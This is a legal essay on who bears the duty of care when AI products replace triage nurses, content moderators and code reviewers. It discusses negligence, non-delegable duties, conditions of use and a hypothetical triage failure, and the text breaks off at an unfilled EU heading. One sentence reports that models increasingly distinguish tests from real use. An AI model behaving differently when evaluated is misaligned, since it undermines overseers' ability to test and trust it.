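# Who Owes the Duty of Care When Human Judgment Is Built into an AI Product

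## What trained staff did and which duties came with the work

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain people, and a person or company that breaches it may have to pay damages. Hospitals, online platforms and software firms have long employed people whose judgment protects others. Nurses decide by telephone how urgently a caller needs help, moderators decide which posts to take down, and engineers check each other's code before it goes into use. Large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, now do some or all of this work, usually inside a product that one company builds on another company's model. When such a product makes a mistake that people were once employed to prevent, lawyers disagree about whether the organisation that deployed it, one of the companies that made it, or possibly nobody owed the injured person a duty of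 care.

Much depends on what the duty was before the handover, and it differed among nurses, moderators and code reviewers.

### The triage nurse

Telephone triage means working out over the phone what a caller's problem is, how urgent it is and what level of care it needs, roughly as the Vermont State Board of Nursing defines it in *Role of the Licensed Practical Nurse in Patient Assessment and Triage* (2018). The nurse does not diagnose. In *Telephone triage nursing* (2023), Rausch, an educator at an advice line in Cleveland, describes the usual course of a call. The nurse takes a short history, picks the written protocol that fits the complaint, works through its questions and decides on an outcome, anywhere from an ambulance to advice on home treatment. Because the nurse cannot see or touch the patient, much depends on listening. In one of Rausch's examples, a caller reports no trouble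 breathing but can only manage a few words at a time, and the nurse has to notice that the caller's answer is wrong.

Staff should send callers with signs of an emergency to hospital, and Rausch advises referring patients to their doctor in doubtful cases. Less qualified staff have less discretion. In Vermont, a licensed practical nurse, who has a narrower scope of practice than a registered nurse, may follow a protocol but must consult a supervisor before advising anyone whose symptoms do not clearly fit it. Similarly, *Nursing Telehealth Practice* (2021), a non-binding opinion from Washington State's regulator, the Nursing Care Quality Assurance Commission, allows nurses to use algorithms and other decision tools but holds them to the same standard of care on the phone as face to face. An older commission statement, *Telehealth/Telenursing For Registered Nurses*, which the 2021 opinion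 appears to have replaced, reserved complex decisions to registered nurses "even when driven by algorithm and protocol".

Nurses make mistakes in telephone triage. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020), 24 physicians assessed 1,294 recorded calls to Danish out-of-hours services. Nurses using decision software rated the caller's need too low, in a way that mattered clinically, in 3.7% of calls, against 7.3% for general practitioners. They also rated the need too high more often, in 9.1% of calls. It is hard to say how much of the nurses' result came from the software and how much from the nurses. *Exploring the role of nurses in after-hours telephone services in regional areas* (2020), a review of the research, cites several studies whose authors thought clinical judgment was necessary in addition to the protocol,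 and one in which nurses admitted to using protocols selectively.

To practise in the United Kingdom, nurses must by law be on the register of the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC), which can strike off a nurse who seriously fails to meet its standards. Those standards, set out in the NMC's *Read The Code online* (2015), require nurses to work within the limits of their competence, refer patients in good time, raise concerns about safety and confirm that any task they delegate is done properly. Nurses must also have indemnity cover, an arrangement to pay claims against them, which most employers provide, according to the NMC. The council plans a new Code for autumn 2027 and says it is likely to cover AI, among other subjects.

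The legal duty of care, which a patient can sue over, is separate from these professional standards. According to the RCN, the nurses' union and professional body, it generally arises only once a practitioner has assumed some responsibility for the patient's care. A nurse who comes across a road accident has no legal duty of care to the injured, even though the Code expects an offer of help, but one who answers a hospital's advice line has clearly assumed some responsibility for the caller's care.

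England's health service has moved much of this judgment into software without a language model. NHS 111, the national urgent-care line, runs on a decision system called NHS Pathways, which according to the RCGP's *NHS pathways national clinical governance group* supports the assessment of more than 15 million calls a year across 111 and about half of the ambulance services. Call handlers who are not clinicians read out its questions. As NHS Pathways' *How it works* explains, questions about life-threatening symptoms come first, and the answers lead step by step to a level of care and a time limit. According to a government answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the licence requires ten weeks of training for each call handler and enough clinicians on every shift to supervise them. NHS Pathways' *Training and continuous quality improvement (CQI)* adds that every user of the system has some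 live calls audited, with more audits for the inexperienced and for those who fall below the minimum standard. A product that talks to the patient by itself removes the call handler, and it also removes the supervision unless somebody decides to keep it.

### The content moderator

A moderator looks at a post that a user or a filter has flagged and decides, often within a minute, whether to leave it up, remove it, limit who sees it or suspend the account. Moderators apply the platform's own rules, which the platform can change at any time. They pass posts involving threats to life, child abuse or terrorism to specialist teams, along with posts that the rules do not clearly cover. They receive a few weeks of training, auditors recheck a sample of their decisions, and their employer is often an outsourcing firm rather than the platform. They need no licence, and no professional body can bar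 them from the work.

Most of the other duties come from statutes, which bind the company rather than the moderator. US federal law requires platforms to report child sexual abuse material they come across, but largely protects them from lawsuits over what their users post. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to give reasons when they remove something and to hear complaints about it. Britain's Online Safety Act puts safety duties on the service, and the communications regulator enforces them. None of these laws clearly allows someone harmed by a missed post to sue the moderator who missed it. The best-known negligence case in the field concerned the duty towards moderators themselves, who sued Facebook over the psychological harm of the work and settled in 2020 for $52 million.

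### The code reviewer

At most software firms, an engineer who wants to change a program first shows the change to a colleague. The colleague checks it for bugs, security holes, missing tests and code that will be hard to understand later, then approves it or sends it back. A change that affects passwords, payments or personal data may go to a security specialist. A reviewer who does not know the part of the program being changed should pass the review to someone who does.

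The reviewer works under an employment contract and has no licence. The American council that sets engineering licensing exams introduced a software exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019 because so few people took it. English law implies a promise to work with reasonable care and skill into every employment contract, but the employee makes that promise to the employer, who might give a reviewer a bad appraisal for missing a security flaw. A customer whose records leaked through that flaw would seek compensation from the firm, normally under the contract of sale or service, and the firm would claim on its insurance.

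When a hospital replaces its nurses, a well-defined duty towards a particular patient already exists, and someone has to take it on. It is doubtful that moderation ever carried such a duty, and in code review the duty depends mostly on what the firm promised its customers.

### Negligence, and answering for somebody else's

Negligence is the law of careless harm, including harm between people who never made a contract. The claimant has to prove four things. First, the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. Second, the defendant breached that duty by doing worse than a reasonable person would have done or, in the case of a professional, worse than a competent member of that profession. Third, the breach caused the harm, which ordinarily means the harm would not have happened without it. Fourth, the claimant suffered a kind of damage that the law compensates and the defendant could have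 foreseen, such as bodily injury. American courts require much the same elements, though details vary from state to state.

Very few cases about AI have reached the English courts, so lawyers there rely on a non-binding statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published in July 2026. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (2026), by Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the statement, reports its main conclusion that nothing in principle stops courts from applying ordinary negligence to harm from AI. The taskforce expects most such claims to concern professional negligence or statements made by AI, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. Causation may be hard to prove when several companies contributed to one failure. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that English courts can, in limited circumstances, apply a looser test that requires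 only that a party's breach materially contributed to the damage.

Patients rarely sue the nurse alone because, under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its staff's negligence in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a patient proves that a nurse was careless on one call, the hospital pays. The rule does not normally cover independent contractors, which matters for platforms that outsource their moderation. It also varies within the EU. Germany's civil code lets an employer avoid liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully, although a patient who has a treatment contract with the hospital can usually overcome that defence.

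Vicarious liability has no direct equivalent for software, because it requires another legal person to have committed a wrong, and an AI system is not a legal person. An employer is still liable in the usual way when an employee uses an AI tool carelessly. But if the tool handled the call by itself, the patient must show that some person or company was careless in building, choosing, setting up or monitoring it, which is much harder than proving that one phone call was handled badly. A hospital could choose a well-tested product, check it sensibly, and still have it give advice that no competent nurse would give. Two other doctrines may help a patient who cannot identify a careless person or company. Under a non-delegable duty, the holder stays liable even when someone else was engaged to perform it. Under strict liability, a producer must pay for harm from a defective product without proof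 that anyone was careless.

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) consider whether regulators could treat software as if it were staff, and think the comparison fails. AI agents, meaning systems that choose their own steps towards a goal, can mistake correlation for cause. An agent bought from outside may also take risks that its user would not accept, and nobody can get a reliable explanation of its actions. I think these are good reasons to doubt that a manager can supervise an agent the way they would supervise an employee.

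They are weaker reasons against holding the hospital liable, since hospitals have never had to predict a nurse's mistake to be liable for it.

### Who knows what along the supply chain

Several parties usually handle a triage product before it reaches a patient. Reed and colleagues trace what each can be expected to know. They call the company in the middle the "deployer" and the organisation at the end the "user". The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" for the organisation that uses the system, and the table follows the Act's definition.

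| Link | Part in a triage product | Knows | Often does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the general-purpose model | The model's limits and its known ways of failing | How a particular hospital will use it |
| Application developer | Turns the model into a triage service | How the parts fit together and how the service did in its own tests | What the model developer found out and kept to itself |
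| Deployer (the hospital) | Puts the service on its phone line | Its patients, its staffing and what a wrong answer would lead to | Faults that the companies upstream have found |
| Affected person | Calls the line | Their own symptoms | Almost everything about the system |

"Upstream" here means towards the makers. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why makers' knowledge fails to reach the organisations using their systems. Companies keep it confidential, they have not noticed the risk themselves, or the risk comes from how two components interact and appears only in use. Even the model developer knows less than its column suggests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Reed and colleagues conclude that regulators should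 keep the organisation using the system as the main responsible party, but also hold the makers responsible according to what each knew and could prevent. Their proposal concerns regulation, and a court hearing an injured patient's claim would still have to find a breach by a particular person or organisation.

### A patient told to wait

An invented case can help compare the competing rules. A hospital runs a night advice line staffed by registered nurses. To cut costs and waiting times, it replaces the nurses with a voice application. A small company built the application on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, rented from a large developer. At eleven one night, a woman of 58 calls about nausea and an ache between her shoulders. The application asks whether she is short of breath. She says no, then describes the pain a few words at a time. The application advises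 her to rest and ring her doctor in the morning. No nurse hears the call. She is having a heart attack, and by the time she reaches a hospital the next day, it has permanently damaged her heart.

Suppose that a competent triage nurse would have sent an ambulance, and that treatment that night would have prevented most of the damage. If a nurse had given the same advice, this would be a fairly ordinary claim against the hospital. When the advice comes from the application, it is not obvious who breached the duty of care. The hospital can point out that it relied on the maker's tests when it bought the product. The application developer can reply that it did not train the model and did not tell the hospital to send the nurses home. The model developer never sold anyone a triage service. The answer may depend on what the contracts say, which uses the makers declared the product fit for, and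 what each of them knew about callers like this one.

People who worry that responsibility will vanish in such a handover may fear any of three losses. The patient may lose someone who must explain the harm and face a court or regulator, or someone who must pay for it. Future callers may lose someone with a reason to prevent the next mistake. When nurses staffed the line, the nurse answered to the regulator, the hospital answered to the court, and the hospital or its insurer paid. Both the nurse and the hospital had reason to be careful, because the nurse could lose a licence and the hospital could lose money and reputation.

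These do not necessarily go together. A public compensation fund could pay the woman in full without anyone explaining what went wrong, and if general taxation financed the fund, none of the companies would have much financial reason to fix the product. An application developer might have to defend itself in court but have no money to pay her. A large model developer could pay easily, but if its contracts cap its losses at a year's fees, an occasional customer claim may cost it less than another round of testing. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for. The term mainly concerns the absence of someone who must answer for the harm, so a court can order payment without closing the gap, and insurers routinely pay without closing it.

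## The view that the organisation keeps the duty it always had

One answer to the triage case is that the hospital keeps its duty of care, so nobody else inherits it. The hospital undertook to give callers competent advice when nurses answered the phone, and it still undertakes to do so now that an application answers. On this view AI is a tool, like a scanner or a thermometer. If the tool is faulty, the hospital compensates the patient and then takes the matter up with whoever made it.

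The most developed version of this view is in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, which six barristers drafted. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement is not binding, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. Lawyers will therefore probably cite this one too.

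Software cannot commit a wrong, so a hospital cannot be vicariously liable for it. The taskforce's January 2026 consultation draft went no further, which might have left a careful hospital with nothing to pay. The most important part of the final version for hospitals is its discussion of non-delegable duties, which is entirely new according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026).

### A duty the hospital cannot hand over

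The leading English case on non-delegable duties is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson at a pool in Essex and suffered a serious brain injury. She blamed the swimming teacher and the lifeguard, who worked for an independent contractor, so the education authority was not vicariously liable for them. The UK Supreme Court nevertheless decided that the authority would have to pay if she could prove that either of them had been careless. Lord Sumption reasoned that a school may hand over the work of keeping pupils safe but remains responsible for whether that work is done carefully.

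Lord Sumption thought such duties exceptional and gave five features that mark them out, leaving aside cases about hazardous work:

1. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection.
2. An existing relationship puts the claimant in the defendant's custody or care, and the defendant has taken on a positive duty to protect them.
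3. The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty.
4. The defendant has delegated an integral part of the duty to a third party, along with the custody or care that goes with it.
5. The third party has been negligent in doing that very work.

Hospitals were among the court's main examples. In 1951, Lord Denning argued that a hospital that accepts a patient must answer for negligent treatment by anyone it engages, employee or not. This was a minority opinion then, but the 2013 judgment endorsed it. The court reasoned partly that parents know little about a school's contractors and only the school can check them. Someone who rings a hospital's advice line is in much the same position, because the hospital decides whether a nurse or an application will answer.

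The taskforce applies this to an NHS trust, the public body that runs a hospital, which buys an AI diagnostic tool and uses it on patients. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot defend itself by blaming the developer. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has taken responsibility for. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe.

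The trust could then seek a contribution from the developer. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a party liable for damage can recover a share of the cost from anyone else liable for the same damage, and the court sets the share according to responsibility. This makes it much easier for a patient to claim, because she can sue the hospital she dealt with and need not work out which of several companies made the mistake.

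The argument is weaker outside hospitals. A platform does not normally take its users into its care, so replacing moderators with a model gives those users no new claim of this kind. A software firm does have contracts with its customers, and English law normally treats a business that contracts to do careful work as promising that whoever does the work will take care. Replacing a code reviewer with a model probably does not change that promise.

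Even a hospital's duty has limits. In one earlier case, the Ministry of Defence was not liable for the negligence of a hospital it had hired to treat soldiers' families, because the army had only arranged the treatment, not provided it. A hospital that only recommended another company's triage app on its website might try the same defence.

### When the tool was wrong and nobody was careless

The fifth feature is hard to apply to the taskforce's example because it requires negligence by the third party. An AI tool is not a third party in the legal sense and cannot be negligent, so the patient presumably has to prove that the developer was. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law*, read the example this way, tying it to the contractor's negligence. Mishcon de Reya describe a broader rule, under which a hospital is likely to be liable whenever AI causes harm that the hospital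 had a duty to protect the patient from, even if the hospital was not negligent in allowing the AI to be used.

The two readings give the same result when the developer was careless. They differ when the developer tested the tool properly and the hospital chose it sensibly, but the tool still gave a patient advice that no competent nurse would give. The patient's claim against the hospital then fails on the narrow reading but succeeds on the broad one. If the hospital pays, it probably cannot recover any of the money, because a contribution claim requires the developer to be liable as well. In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), Clyde & Co expects defendants to argue that a clinician who reasonably relied on a faulty tool breached no duty, which would leave the patient to look for a claim against the developer.

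The broad reading has some support. When nurses did the work, a court compared the advice with what a competent nurse would have given, and did not ask whether the hospital had recruited and trained the nurse well. In an earlier House of Lords case, Lord Browne-Wilkinson suggested that a hospital could be liable for a staff member's negligent act even if that staff member owed the patient no separate duty. If the duty belongs to the hospital, a court could judge the application's advice by the same standard, regardless of how the software produced it.

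But Lord Browne-Wilkinson was describing negligent acts by people, and Lord Sumption warned against letting the exception displace the rule that liability depends on fault. Parliament could settle the point. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Morgan to create vicarious liability for AI by statute. Until Parliament acts, the claim that the hospital keeps exactly the duty it had is easiest to defend where some person or company was careless.

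### What the makers owe

The taskforce thinks that others can owe patients a duty as well as the hospital. For example, an application developer whose product helps radiologists read scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the product was likely to make errors, that radiologists would find the errors hard to detect and that the errors would cause harm. The taskforce cites *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), a Canadian case about a breast implant, as an example of how responsibility can be divided between a doctor and a medical supplier.

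A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer may not have foreseen the one that caused harm. The taskforce therefore thinks a model developer is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. In the draft, according to Bristows' *Can AI be sued*, "insufficiently tested" meant that a company further down the supply chain, such as an application developer, had not done the tests it should have. A model developer may still owe a duty for foreseeable harm from a foreseeable use. By late 2026 a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected people to use its model for medical advice, but it could more plausibly argue that nobody could have expected the model to answer a hospital phone line unsupervised.

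A narrow exception also applies to a defendant who creates a "source of danger" that somebody else misuses. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the Court of Appeal allowed a claim to proceed against a shipbroker accused of selling an old ship for scrap, knowing that workers in Bangladesh would probably break it up in dangerous conditions. The taskforce thinks it "not impossible" that a court would similarly treat the developer of a dangerous model that lacks suitable safeguards. It expects such cases to be rare, and compares the developer of a general-purpose model to a knife manufacturer, who also knows that some buyers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubt the comparison because a misused model could do much more damage. The exception would not help the triage patient much, since nobody misused the application.

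The taskforce's remarks on autonomy matter more to her. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce considers the developer, the deployer or both highly likely to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Most of the responsibility stays with the nurse and the hospital when a tool suggests an answer to the nurse, but the developer is also exposed to liability when the product answers the caller by itself.

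### What counts as careful use of AI

When a professional uses AI, English courts will apply the tests they have long applied to doctors. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that a judge may reject that opinion if it has no logical basis. The taskforce sees no need for a new test, but what competent professionals do will change as AI spreads.

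According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce would expect professionals to check that a system suits the task, especially if it is new or its maker has no track record. They should also tell clients about the system where appropriate, understand it well enough to use it, and review its output. Skipping the review is likely to be negligent. In the United States, the American College of Radiology has published a guideline for using AI in imaging that covers testing a product locally before use and monitoring its performance afterwards. An opinion in an Arizona appeal case called such guidelines useful evidence of the legal standard, though they do not set that standard by themselves.

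A nurse exercised professional care by listening to the caller and choosing the right protocol, but a hospital that has bought an application now does so by testing it and checking a sample of its calls.

The taskforce also thinks that professionals may be negligent for *not* using AI. Its examples are a radiologist who does without a system that is highly effective at finding tumours and available at reasonable cost, an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud in a very large set of similar transactions, and a solicitor who never advises a client to consider AI for reviewing a mass of documents.

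Berz argues that good performance is not enough to create such a duty. The article covers diagnostic tools that support a doctor and excludes chatbots and other generative systems. Berz would have a court fault a doctor for ignoring a tool only if the tool had regulatory approval and the endorsement of a body such as NICE (which advises the NHS on treatments and devices), and the doctor had enough information to understand what the tool can do and why it gave a particular result. Once those conditions were met, a doctor would need a good clinical reason to depart from the tool's advice.

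Several arguments support this view. A tool that beats the average doctor may not beat the one treating the patient. A good average can also hide poor results for patients with rare conditions or from groups that rarely appear in the training data. Laboratory scores may not carry over to hospitals, and Berz cites research in which models of a widely used kind missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries.

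Doctors can also misread a correct result. Berz gives the example of routine mammograms in a group of women, 1% of whom have breast cancer. The test detects 90% of cancers but wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, it will flag nine of the ten who have cancer and about 89 of the 990 who do not. A woman with a positive result therefore has roughly a 9% chance of having cancer, but a doctor who looked only at the 90% figure might tell her that she almost certainly has it.

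The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a response to the draft, makes a similar objection to the radiologist example. The association thinks that failing to use cutting-edge technology is unlikely to be negligent until large studies have shown its benefit and clinical guidelines recommend it. The objection is telling because the association's lawyers act for injured people and would gain from a wider duty.

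The disagreement is mostly about when the duty begins, since Berz accepts that it can arise. Endorsement seems a sensible condition, because few doctors can evaluate an AI system alone. Requiring an explanation of each result is more doubtful. If NICE had recommended a tool after good trials, and the tool reliably found tumours that radiologists missed, a patient whose tumour went unnoticed could reasonably object that the doctor had ignored the tool only because its results could not be explained.

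Some doctors fear blame whichever way they decide. In mock-jury research reported by AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, jurors were more likely to side with a radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. In Britain the Medical Protection Society, which helps doctors defend claims, has warned ministers that doctors could become a "liability sink" for AI mistakes, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*. The society has an obvious interest in moving claims towards the makers of AI tools, and wants Parliament to extend strict product liability to those tools. The current rules mostly exclude pure software. A non-delegable duty would help the society's members a little, since the patient could claim against the hospital without proving that any doctor was careless.

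### The airline and its chatbot

One small case shows how the view applies when a firm tries to deny responsibility for its software. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but another page of the website, which the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for about C$1,630 and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the money.

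In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the Civil Resolution Tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that the airline owed Moffatt, as a customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. He also found that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

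Lawyers cite the case widely, but it is a weak precedent. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada sent an employee to argue the case, provided no information about how the chatbot worked, and relied on contract terms that it did not produce. As a result, Rivers did not have to consider what a careful airline would have done, or whether the company that built the chatbot shared the blame.

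The airline also knew its own refund policy and could have checked the chatbot's answers against it. A hospital that uses a triage application has no list of right answers for every caller. It would have to show that it had taken care over a product whose mistakes often become clear only after a patient gets worse.

In England the taskforce reaches much the same result on chatbots. A&O Shearman report that a court would probably treat a chatbot's words as the firm's own if the firm presents the chatbot as speaking with the firm's authority, and would be unlikely to attribute them to the developer. A clear warning that AI wrote the answer and nobody checked it may weaken a claim against the firm. A hospital probably could not rely much on such a warning if it also invited sick people to follow the advice.

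### Paying for something the hospital cannot fix

Critics can fairly ask why a hospital should be liable for faults in a model it cannot inspect. A school can watch a swimming teacher give a lesson and replace the teacher if it goes badly. A hospital can make test calls to an application, but it cannot examine how the developer trained the model or correct a fault it finds. That weakens the argument that only the organisation can check its contractors, because here the contractors know far more than the organisation does.

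The UK Supreme Court gave a partial answer in the swimming case. Lord Sumption wrote that a defendant with a non-delegable duty is liable even though it may have no control over the environment in which the contractor causes the injury. Its liability depends on its control over the claimant for the purpose of the work it undertook. By the same reasoning, a hospital's lack of control over the model would probably not excuse it. The hospital also decides some things that neither maker can decide for it, such as whether to buy the application, whether a nurse listens in and when to switch it off. Liability gives the hospital a reason to make those decisions carefully. It will do less to improve the model, unless the hospital can pass some of the cost back to the makers or threaten to switch suppliers.

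According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks a court may be more likely to find that an application developer has taken on a duty of care if the developer has issued updates to deal with risks of harm. The taskforce relies on *Tulip Trading* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that developers who actively maintained cryptocurrency software owed duties to the currency's owners. The prospect of such a duty could discourage developers from fixing faults. The firm's lawyers think this risk is small, because a developer that left a known fault alone would make injuries more likely and, if a court found a duty anyway, would look careless.

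A developer who keeps changing the product after the sale also has some of the control that the hospital lacks. A hospital might test one version in March and have another on its phone line in June. If the new version introduced the fault, it would be odd to treat the developer as only a supplier of equipment. The hospital would keep its duty, and the developer would owe one too.

Proof is also a problem because the patient can see even less of the system than the hospital can. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers fears a "justice gap" if courts decide that something a system learned for itself broke the chain of causation between the maker's choices and the injury. The taskforce is more optimistic. According to Mandagere, it compares AI with a child, whose limited independence does not usually relieve an adult of responsibility.

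Courts can also draw conclusions from missing records. Berz describes a case in which an employer had not taken compulsory noise measurements, so the court looked more favourably on the worker's evidence. In another, a missing call log did not count against the defendant because nobody had a duty to keep it. A claim over a hospital's AI advice line could therefore depend on whether the hospital had to keep recordings and system logs.

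### The woman on the night line

Suppose the woman the application told to rest sues the hospital. Her simplest argument is that the hospital itself was careless. It relied on the maker's tests and had no nurse listening to the calls. The taskforce regards a lack of oversight as likely negligence. The hospital could reply that a responsible body of medical opinion now accepts unsupervised AI triage. It might struggle to find such a body in 2026, but the defence will become stronger if these products prove safer than nurses.

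She must then show that the carelessness caused the heart damage, and how hard this is depends on which failure she proves. If the hospital should have kept a nurse on the line, it is easy, since a competent nurse would have noticed her broken speech and sent an ambulance. If the hospital only had to test the application more thoroughly, she must show that better tests would have included callers who deny being short of breath while plainly struggling to breathe, and that the hospital would have acted on the results.

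If the hospital was careful, she can still argue that it owed her a non-delegable duty. The hospital will say that she was at home, free to hang up and call an ambulance, and so was never in its care. It can point to *Farraj* (2009), in which a hospital was not liable for an outside laboratory's mistake because the patient whose sample it had sent there was not under its treatment. She can answer that she rang the hospital for advice about her own symptoms and followed it. *Darnley v Croydon* (2018) partly helps her. According to Foster's *Whose duty of care?*, it establishes that an NHS trust must take reasonable care not to give misleading information that could foreseeably cause physical injury, even when non-clinical staff give it. But *Darnley* does not decide whether that duty is non-delegable, and no reported English case has settled the point for an AI advice line.

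If she gets past that objection, she will probably still have to prove that the application developer was careless, for instance because it never tested the product on people who were short of breath. The hospital will defend the developer's work against her and then attack it in its own claim for a contribution. The model developer will probably stay out of the case unless somebody can show that it knew its model missed this kind of sign and that hospitals were using the model this way.

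Neither side is likely to help its case by blaming the woman for answering no when the application asked about her breathing. Part of the nurse's job had been to notice when a caller's answer was wrong. A claimant's own fault can reduce damages, but according to Mills & Reeve, the taskforce thinks courts are less likely to find fault with people who are not using AI commercially.

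## The view that the duty follows the stated conditions of use

A second answer to the triage case is that responsibility depends on the maker's conditions of use. Makers usually state what a product is for, who should use it, in what setting and with what checks. The maker is responsible for what went wrong unless the hospital departed from those conditions, in which case the hospital is responsible. A hospital that bought a tool to assist nurses and then used it without any nurses, for example, would have taken on the risk itself.

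"Conditions-of-use doctrine" is a convenient name for an idea that several separate rules share, though no court applies a single doctrine by that name. Some of these rules determine which software a regulator must review, and others determine whom a maker must warn. The EU's AI Act will use the idea to assign duties before anybody gets hurt.

The best defence of this view is that no maker can test every use. A company can test its product on certain patients in certain hospitals, publish the results and tell buyers what it didn't test. Beyond that, it depends on trained users to adapt, as a doctor does when lowering a dose that suits most people for a patient with weak kidneys. In an opinion that Bexis (2026) quotes on a blog about drug and device law, a court reasoned that a manufacturer's generalised information "cannot explain the complex intricacies of the human body", so an informed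 person has to help choose the treatment. A maker that had to answer for every use a buyer could think of might charge for risks it couldn't measure, or stop selling to hospitals.

### What the product is for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, treats software as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Software that analyses images of the retina to control entry to a building, an example in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is therefore not a device, but software that examined the same images for eye disease would be.

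The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its label, its advertising, what sales staff tell buyers and how the product works, even if the maker says it intended something else. But a maker's knowledge that doctors use its device for another purpose does not by itself create a new intended use. American law leaves such "off-label" use to the doctor's professional judgment, and a doctor who judges badly may face a malpractice claim. This simple division of responsibility works because the doctor chose how to use the device.

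### Whom the maker must warn

American courts let the makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices warn the doctor instead of the patient. The courts call the doctor a learned intermediary. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) explains that an adequate warning to the clinician discharges the maker's duty to the patient. The clinician's duty to pass the warning on comes from the law of malpractice and informed consent. The law firm Winston & Strawn gives three premises for the rule: doctors have the knowledge to weigh the risks, deal with the patient directly, and are best placed to give personal advice.

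The intermediary doesn't have to be a doctor. According to a survey of state law by the firm Reed Smith, the Alabama Supreme Court held in *Morguson v. 3M* (2003) that a device maker had to warn the physicians and perfusionists who used its device. Perfusionists run the heart-lung machine during surgery. A court could plausibly treat a triage nurse the same way.

A nurse's presence is not enough to relieve the maker of its duty to warn patients, however. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), which Etkin and Joralemon cite for the rule, a baby developed polio after a nurse at a Texas county clinic gave the child an oral vaccine with no doctor present. The nurse had read the maker's warning but did not pass it on, because that was not the clinic's practice. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict against the maker. The maker had reason to know that clinics gave the vaccine to everyone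 who came without anyone weighing the risk for each child, so it should have made sure that a warning reached the parents.

The sophisticated user rule covers people who already know the danger. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a trained air-conditioning technician sued over a toxic gas that forms when refrigerant is heated. The California Supreme Court ruled that the manufacturer had no duty to warn, because technicians with that training knew or should have known of the risk. A related rule lets a supplier rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn others, but in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016) the same court required proof that the supplier actually and reasonably relied on the buyer.

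These rules fit code review fairly well, because a professional engineer can read the code and should know that an AI reviewer misses some security holes. They fit a hospital less well, because the rule is about knowledge of the particular danger. Everyone who buys a triage application knows that it can make mistakes, but a hospital may not know that the application ignores the sound of a caller's breathing unless the developer has said so.

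Both rules also concern only warnings. A maker that warned everybody properly can still be liable if it designed the product badly.

### Misuse that the maker could see coming

The main limit on all these rules is foreseeable misuse. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on crash drove the steering column into a driver's head. General Motors argued that it did not intend its cars for collisions. The court answered that collisions are a predictable result of driving, so a manufacturer must take reasonable care to limit the injuries they cause.

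AI companies face the same problem when they offer health advice but say it is not for diagnosis. Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith writing for lawyers who defend manufacturers, warns that this disclaimer may not be enough. If a product takes in medical records, analyses symptoms and suggests whether to seek care, claimants will argue that its design invites the reliance the disclaimer forbids, and courts have been sceptical of misuse defences in such cases. Lanphear adds that the disclaimer may also depend on what the AI tells users who ask whether they are getting medical advice, since an answer that contradicts the disclaimer would leave it with little force.

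The European Parliament and Council took a similar line in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. Since 2 December 2026, one amendment has banned the sale of AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not designed for this purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Regulators must consider foreseeable misuse when judging those precautions.

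Foreseeability protects the public, but it makes the stated conditions less useful for deciding who is responsible. The more ways a maker can expect people to ignore its instructions, the less those instructions protect the maker. A general-purpose model is an extreme case because its developer seldom declares it fit for a particular job and mostly publishes a usage policy listing what customers may not do.

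### Intended purpose in the EU

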